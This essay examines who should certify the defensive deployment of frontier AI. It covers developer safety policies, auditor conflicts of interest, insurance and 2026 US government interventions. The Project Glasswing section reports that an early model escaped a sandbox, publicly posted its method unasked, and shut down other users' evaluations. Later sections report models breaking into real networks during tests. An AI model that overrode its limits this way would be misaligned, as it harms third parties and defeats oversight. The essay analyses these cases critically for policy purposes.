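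The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains two conditional promises to delay, both about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

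Neither promise covers the case where a careless rival is close behind. That is when a developer is most likely to consider defensive deployment and will feel the most pressure to overrate its own system. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but its firm commitments apply only when waiting is relatively safe. Anthropic also judges for itself how close and how careless its rivals are, which is the estimate a self-interested developer is most likely to get wrong.

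### Who signs

Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment that depends on it should go ahead.

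Normally the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards, though the Trust has a larger role in some cases. The Trust is a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

| Situation | Who must approve the report | External review the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
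| Marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision | The board and the Trust as well | None |
| The report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions | Depends on the argument, as above | At least one outside reviewer, who comments publicly |
| The Trust asks for a review | Depends on the argument, as above | A public or private review, by reviewers the Trust has approved |

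The approval rule for marginal risk analysis is a real check, because Anthropic needs the agreement of the Trust, whose members don't share in the company's profits, to use the most self-serving kind of argument. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. But a defensive deployment rests on the claim that the system will reduce danger, and Anthropic could avoid the rule by presenting that claim as an ordinary weighing of risks against benefits. The chief executive and the officer could then approve the deployment without the Trust's agreement.

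Anthropic must get an external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for a review. A model counts as "highly capable" if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Redactions are significant if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the report's conclusions were right. If a model could attack a country's networks but couldn't dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic would need an external review only if the Trust asked for one, however much of the report Anthropic redacted.

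The reviewers' comments may also arrive after the executives have acted. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. They can publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a deployment. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes external reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider a report.

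About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The chief executive and the officer, who apply the policy, also draft changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The policy went through nine versions in less than three years. Some changes made it stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the Trust ask for external reviews. But a rule that a developer can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient gives outsiders limited assurance about what the developer will do in a crisis.

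### The defence of version 3

Karnofsky led the rewrite and has defended it vigorously. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for letting people believe it had bound itself to pause, but he thinks the promise was a mistake. He argues that if a careful developer paused alone, some competitors close behind would take advantage.

He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting. There may be a long period in which nobody can show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one of its models would not help people build biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period might appear to be raising a false alarm.

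The old rule also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, since such a finding could halt the company. Karnofsky expects them to describe high risks more honestly under the new policy, because doing so no longer commits them to stopping.

That argument is reasonable for risk reports, but it is a problem for self-certification. A certifier has to be able to refuse certification and enforce the refusal. If a developer can assess its system honestly only when no decision depends on the assessment, someone else should make the certification decision.

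Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mostly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have signalled that the company took the danger seriously, and they expect much less alarm if the company instead publishes a report admitting high risk but justifying deployment. On reflection they were more favourable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the new reports, especially because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

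Their remaining objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so for now it "will effectively be grading its own homework". They suggest requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain ability level, whatever argument the executives relied on. That would fix the problem for defensive deployments with little added burden. They also worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

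Some people have lost trust in Anthropic over the change. Williams and Freund describe complaints that the company had made its promise to pause look more binding than it was, and they understand why these critics might also doubt its new commitments. A company that certifies its own system asks people to take its word on a question of life and death, and fewer will do so if they think an earlier promise misled them. Their loss of trust is not, however, evidence that a particular model is misaligned.

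In its own policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. It presents its internal self-certification procedure as what a company can do until such bodies exist. A developer with a finished system and a careless rival may not be able to wait for them, which is a reason to set them up beforehand.

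### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also has a clause on competitors, which is tighter in some ways. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must announce the change publicly, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

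OpenAI's clause responds to something a rival has already done, while Anthropic's second version also covered something a rival was about to do. It is harder to exaggerate what a rival has done than what it might do. But the strength of a promise to remain safer than the other developer depends on how safe that developer is. If the least careful company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still keep the promise.

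At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and stated that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That version also required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level of ability.

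At all three companies, insiders decide whether a rival's conduct justifies taking more risk. Unlike Anthropic's 2023 exception, none of these clauses on rivals requires the developer to show that its system would make the rival less dangerous.

### Project Glasswing

The closest example so far of a defensive deployment is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 under the new policy. It let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to secure their software. The example is modest because the main threat was human attackers and the partners had agreed to take part. But a developer had judged a powerful and potentially dangerous system safe enough to use for protection.

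Anthropic made the judgment itself, starting in February, before its staff could use the model widely. It was worried enough about the model's abilities to hold it back for 24 hours, which it had never done before. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation. Internal use began on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect.

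Anthropic later explained that this review had missed the most worrying behaviour because the team had not tested the model enough on long tasks and the short deadline had encouraged it to look for blatant failures. In one later test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model did so and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations belonging to all the other users, despite warnings to be careful.

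Anthropic changed the model's training in response, and reported that the final version showed no such severe misbehaviour. In its published case for release, it judged catastrophic risks to be low overall. It considered the model the best aligned it had ever released, but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up much more dangerous climbs. It concluded that the model's benefits, particularly for cyber defence, justified its "seemingly-manageable risks".

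That conclusion weighs the system's own risk against the protection it offers, as a decision about defensive deployment should, but Anthropic quantified neither. Its formal risk procedure also didn't cover cyberattacks, the most obvious danger. The policy's four categories were two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in sensitive settings, and automated research. Anthropic therefore decided largely at its own discretion how far to share a model with exceptional hacking skills. The approval rule for marginal risk analysis was also irrelevant, because Anthropic believed the misalignment risk was very low in both absolute and marginal terms.

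People outside the company saw some of the evidence before the release. Anthropic gave the model to METR, the research organisation Epoch AI and other testers, including government bodies it did not name. Outside testers found, among other things, that an early version could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic took the results into account, but the testers had no power to block the release. Partners had already been using the model for weeks when Anthropic published its risk assessment on 7 April, in which it wrote that some external reviewers would be allowed to see the redacted passages.

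One finding depended especially heavily on trust. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor much more than Anthropic's earlier trend suggested, which might have meant that AI was already speeding up AI research dramatically. Anthropic concluded that human researchers were responsible for the improvement. Its most direct evidence was interviews with those researchers, but it acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

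Anthropic may have broken its own rule about when to publish a discussion of a model's risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critical commentary, points out that the policy required one once Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, after many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks. Anthropic could reply that giving a few companies early access was not a public deployment, a term that the policy left undefined. The commentary argues that this distinction is unprincipled, because the April release also went to a limited group and Anthropic treated it as covered by the rule.

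The same commentary is less definite about another deadline. Anthropic had 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant additional risks, but the policy did not say when it had to make that determination, and the July 2026 version still doesn't. These are small matters compared with the danger of a misaligned system, as the commentary acknowledges, but outsiders can't establish whether a developer has broken a rule when the developer writes it, interprets it and decides when its deadline starts.

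Most of the incidents that followed involved later models. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a separate case, described earlier, Mythos 5 harmed real people and organisations during a British government test.

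These cases show the same weakness that Anthropic had reported in Mythos Preview, a readiness to override limits to finish a task. Mythos Preview was a different model doing different work, so they don't prove that Anthropic was wrong about it. They also show that testing can itself cause the harm that a certifier is trying to prevent. A developer that tests a system for defensive work is already running it, usually before anyone outside the company has approved it.

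Anthropic had warned its partners about this weakness and urged them not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless act could cause damage that was hard to reverse. A partner could easily follow that advice when using the model to search a copy of its code for flaws, but not when letting it change a working hospital network. So even on Anthropic's own terms, the model was fit for only part of the job in the running example.

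Anthropic's decision to keep the model off general sale deserves more trust than its decision to let partners use it. The first decision cost Anthropic revenue, so outsiders have some reason to believe that it really thought the model too dangerous for the public. They should discount this a little, because announcing a model too powerful to sell is also good advertising. The second decision brought Anthropic influence and goodwill, so its claim that the model was safe enough for partners needed much more support. A government could accept a developer's decision to withhold a model but require someone else to confirm a decision to deploy it.

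## Would outside auditors remove the developer's conflict of interest?

An outside auditor could confirm or reject a developer's decision to deploy without judging its own work. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has its own reason to approve. A strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one, so a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work even if nobody takes a bribe.

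A little leniency from an auditor can change whether a pass justifies deployment. In the running example, the better test catches 80 of every 100 misaligned systems and misses 20. If an auditor reports three in ten of the failures as passes, 44 misaligned systems pass along with the 900 sound ones, and p after a pass rises from 2.2% to 4.7%. That is above the break-even of 4.3%, so the developer should no longer deploy on the basis of a pass.

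### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different rules would help comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Despite these safeguards, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

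Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, of which about half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
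- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear if the regulator learned the truth.

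The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still skip the measurements if there were no repeat visits, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if they were not assigned at random. An AI law that adopted only one of these changes might therefore achieve much less.

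If the whole package worked as well for AI, the auditor in the running example would pass 6% of failures instead of 30%. That would lower p to about 2.7%, and the developer could deploy. But Gujarat had advantages that AI auditing lacks. The engineers knew how to measure smoke and waste water, so a second reading could expose a false first one. Repeating an AI test could show that the auditor had skipped it or misreported the result, but two honest auditors could both run the test and miss the same hidden fault. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year. With only three or four qualified AI auditors, even random assignment would soon send the same auditor back to the same developer.

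### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled loans into securities usually chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later lost most of their value. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warns of the same conflict of interest in AI auditing.

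Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that some of the agencies' errors weren't honest ones. Griffin and Tang compared two teams' judgments of bundled debt within a single agency. The internal monitoring team was more accurate than the business-minded team responsible for the ratings, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study shows how much of the crisis was due to fees, since many people with no fees at stake also misjudged the mortgage market.

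Later reforms mostly left this arrangement in place. In 2002, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change their financial auditors regularly, but Congress declined. In 2008, the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect their fees up front, so an agency that gives a bad rating keeps its fee but can still lose the next contract. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

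### Who hires the AI auditors

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for four layers of control at each company, which Infosecurity Magazine lists as technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to Business Standard, the accord does not set up a single government-appointed auditor or testing method, so each company finds its own. People without a financial stake could choose the auditor, as Anthropic's Trust does for some reviews, but no company is obliged to let them.

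CNA (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. The auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist. The board committees will aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor that reports to independent directors is somewhat better protected than one that reports to the executives who want to deploy. Still, if the auditor finds that the safeguards don't work, the company can keep using the model while the committee has them fixed.

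Auditors may also feel pressure from the government. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wants the government's goodwill might avoid evaluators that officials dislike, even competent ones.

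Illinois has gone further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflicts, and must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But the developer still picks the auditor. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for any company the audit rule covers.

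The most ambitious American scheme is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check developers against safety goals set by law. It would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before a House committee. The bill would override state audit requirements like the one in Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

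The developer would have to show an IVO unredacted records and let it examine systems and question staff, including about models that the developer uses only internally. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it.

The bill is weaker on independence. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations and does not specify who pays IVOs or whether a developer may replace one it dislikes. Weil expects developers to select and pay them. The bill also requires an annual compliance audit, and it bars the developer from making the fee for that audit depend on the result.

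After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill penalises a developer that doesn't reply but sets no penalty for rejecting the advice, though regulations might add one. A developer also doesn't have to wait for a favourable report before deploying a model. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can then suspend the model, and defying that order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

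| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | What a bad report can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The regulator, but not the plant | The regulator could fine or close the plant |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Nothing directly; a board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
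| Illinois law | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Nothing directly; the attorney general can seek fines for violations |
| FRONTIER Act's IVOs | The developer, from licensed bodies | Not specified | Not specified, though the government can revoke its licence | The model, if the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order |

The bill gives IVOs one good reason to report problems. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but it keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and given adequate advice that the developer ignored. But losing a licence is a small penalty after a catastrophe, and the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over the catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct.

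Much therefore depends on the officials who license IVOs. Weil argues that these officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVOs' technical judgments, and that a government with such expertise would have much less reason to use IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, predicts that the office will be unprepared and underpowered.

Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of IVOs, gives a different reason for them in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that the government can't run the tests itself because adequate tests don't exist yet. In her view, the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and a proper market would bring in money and talent. She is right about the missing tests, and a steady income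 would probably help. But auditors in a market develop the tests their customers will pay for. If those customers are developers, auditors may put more effort into tests that are quick and easy to pass than into tests that find hidden faults.

### What an auditor gets to see

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest can judge only what it sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much others can rely on an audit.

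At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model and sees limited internal information about the system and the decisions around it. This is the best that current practice achieves. A level 2 audit takes months and also covers the company's general practices. The auditor gets a partial view of the system's inner workings and relies less on the company's word. At level 3, the auditor would also see more sensitive material and search for deliberate deception. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

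Lower-level audits can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The paper suggests using higher levels when a company has a strong incentive to cut corners. A developer that wants approval before its lead runs out has a very strong one, so defensive deployment seems to need a level of audit that nobody can yet provide.

An audit can also be accurate but cover a different version of the system from the one deployed. Developers run many versions of their models, and internal versions may have wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tests the public version, with all its filters on, learns little about a version that can change a hospital's network. Even one new tool can change a model's risk, so Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

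To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It treats who else might pay for audits as an urgent, open question. A bad report would not by itself stop a deployment. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or hope to insure them, so they could gain from the market they recommend, though they also know better than most people what auditors can't see.

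### Risks from rivals are outside the audit

None of these audits would show whether a defensive deployment was justified. Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls work, and in Illinois they check whether it has complied with the law. Brundage and colleagues limit audits to harms directly attributable to the company's action or inaction. At best, such an audit helps to estimate p. It does not estimate the risk from rivals if the system is not deployed, or how much the system would reduce that risk.

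The FRONTIER Act comes closer because its test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could count protection from rivals' AI as a benefit, but it would have a right of access only to the developer that retained it, so it would know little about the rivals. It could also count commercial and medical benefits, so it might approve a very useful system that failed the break-even rule. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so the IVO would not have to consider the danger if the government itself used the system for defence.

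Somebody still has to supply the missing numbers, and the developer will probably offer its own. If the developer exaggerates the danger from rivals, an honest audit of p won't correct that, and might make the whole calculation seem more credible.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would replace the auditors with insurers. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and an insurer would examine a developer before covering it. The insurer would have to pay claims if it underestimated the risk and would lose the customer if it overestimated it. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay, without having to judge any AI model. Insurers would also have a reason to keep watching the developer after selling a policy, because they would benefit from any further fall in risk, as the Institute explains in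 a blog post.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. Fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down, backed it when it began in 1894. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because a dangerous appliance would usually hurt the people who buy it. An AI system's victims are often strangers to both the developer and its customers, so customers' demand for safety is a weaker check.

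CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives some reason to doubt that insurers can act as outside auditors. Insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to make clients reduce it. Weil replies that insurers covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors without any record of losses, and that they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate, which would at least reward developers for openness.

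For ordinary damage, such as a repair that shut down a hospital's computers for a week, the proposal looks better than an auditor paid by the developer. It works much worse for a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion to lose. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. If an AI system did that much damage, the insurer would go bankrupt after paying less than 1% of it, so it would price the catastrophe as if it were 160 times smaller. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would make a claim, so the insurer would have no financial reason to care whether p was 2% or 6%.

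Weil concedes that insurance is not enough for the most extreme risks. He would keep public oversight of those risks, make insurers liable for false risk assessments, and have courts award punitive damages after near misses. He also argues that the precautions insurers would demand against smaller losses, such as better containment and monitoring, are largely the ones that prevent catastrophes. That is plausible for reckless systems like those that broke into other companies' networks in 2026, because their victims could sue, but less plausible for a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Such a system would generate no claims until then, so its developer's premiums would stay low.

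Governments can help pay for the damage, as they have by acting as insurers of last resort for nuclear accidents and terrorism (Trout, 2024). Another idea is to make every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Both would increase the compensation available, but neither could compensate the people killed.

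Sharing the cost might, however, correct a different fault in ordinary insurance. An insurer pays if its client's system does harm but gains nothing if the system prevents a rival's catastrophe. In the running example, deploying after the better test lowers total risk, but the insurer bears only the new 2.2% risk and would prefer that the developer not deploy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers who shared liability might form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or agree to develop and share safety methods. A mutual would have to pay whether the deployed system or another member's caused the damage, so it would have a financial interest in both the harm that deployment might cause and the harm it might prevent. But the developers would own it, and a foreign state project that refused to join would neither contribute to its funds nor admit its inspectors.

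## Can a national government give the certificate?

A developer can dismiss its auditor or decline to join a mutual, but it can't opt out of its country's laws. A national government can order a developer to keep a system switched off and punish it for disobeying. It can do the same to every other developer on its territory, which affects the break-even calculation.

Suppose half of the 10% risk from rivals in the running example came from companies in the same country, and the government stopped them. The remaining risk would be about 5%. If the defensive system cut that by the same proportion as before, to 3%, the break-even would fall from 4.3% to about 2.1%. The system that passed the better test, with p at 2.2%, would then be slightly too dangerous to deploy. Unlike a developer, a government can stop some of the rivals, so it can consider whether doing that would be safer than deploying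 any system.

An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk its citizens should accept. Voters can remove it, legislators can question its officials, and courts can strike down unlawful orders. Its intelligence services probably know more than any developer about foreign AI projects, although they can be badly wrong. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but invading forces found no stockpiles.

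### Washington in the summer of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for the voluntary access of up to 30 days described earlier. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers and officials then jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long early access may last. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that nobody knows what happens if officials still object when the 30 days run out.

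The classified tests measure how well a model can hack. A misaligned model would get the same result as an aligned one with the same skills, so even a well-run process would reveal little about p. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift away from AI safety, meaning aligning systems with human values, and towards protection from threats such as cyberattacks.

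A week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

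On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

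The order therefore stopped a defensive deployment along with a commercial product. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations first. The letter is probably the closest any government came in 2026 to authorising a particular defensive deployment. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Both models were available again on 1 July.

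Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that general release followed on 9 July, after government tests and talks that led OpenAI to make many changes.

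Officials gave conflicting public accounts of whether the government had approved new models. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later a White House official denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone make release decisions.

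If no permission exists, no official has accepted the risk. After a disaster, the government could blame the company for freely choosing to deploy the model, and the company could reply that the government had tested it and raised no objection. A certificate is supposed to prevent this by recording a named body's judgment before anyone acts.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the June order called for in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

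### Did the order of 12 June meet the tests of legitimacy?

The order had a doubtful legal basis. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule behind the second provision concerns military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China. The letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world and did not mention any military-intelligence use.

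It isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions. The Harvard essay doubts that this argument is enough, because the rules don't treat showing a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible on its face, but noted that in January the House had felt it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

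No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Commerce published no standard that Fable 5 had failed. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities and what would get the restriction lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic claimed that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the demonstration code that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but without a published standard nobody outside could tell whether the result mattered.

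The government also gave few reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to another part of the department. He also said that such a letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

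Anthropic also had no formal way to appeal to the department. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter lifting the controls reserved the right to reimpose them, without giving criteria or promising notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm is not neutral, since its lawyers represented Legion. A developer can still sue, but a ruling may come too late to help much. *What Should Be Done*, the commentary by a former White House staffer, observes that a company earns back a large part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release. A company that won its case a year later would already have lost most of the income it sued to protect.

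### Arbitrary licensing or reasonable caution?

The government's supporters give a different account of the days before the order. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to make a cyber weapon usable through Fable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

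There is a good argument for the order even if the officials were unsure of their facts. An export lawyer quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* says the conservative move is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. A mistaken pause costs money and delays some defensive work, but nobody can undo an attack that a mistaken release made possible. The same reasoning would lead a careful developer to hold back a system whose safety it doubted.

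The argument is much stronger for the first weekend than for the third week, because by then officials had had time to test the claim and write down what they found. It also works only if the paused model is unusually dangerous, since attackers could otherwise switch to another one. The government's record here is mixed. In mid-June it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable skills, but within two weeks it had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. That suggests officials were concerned about a level of ability and were not simply pursuing one company.

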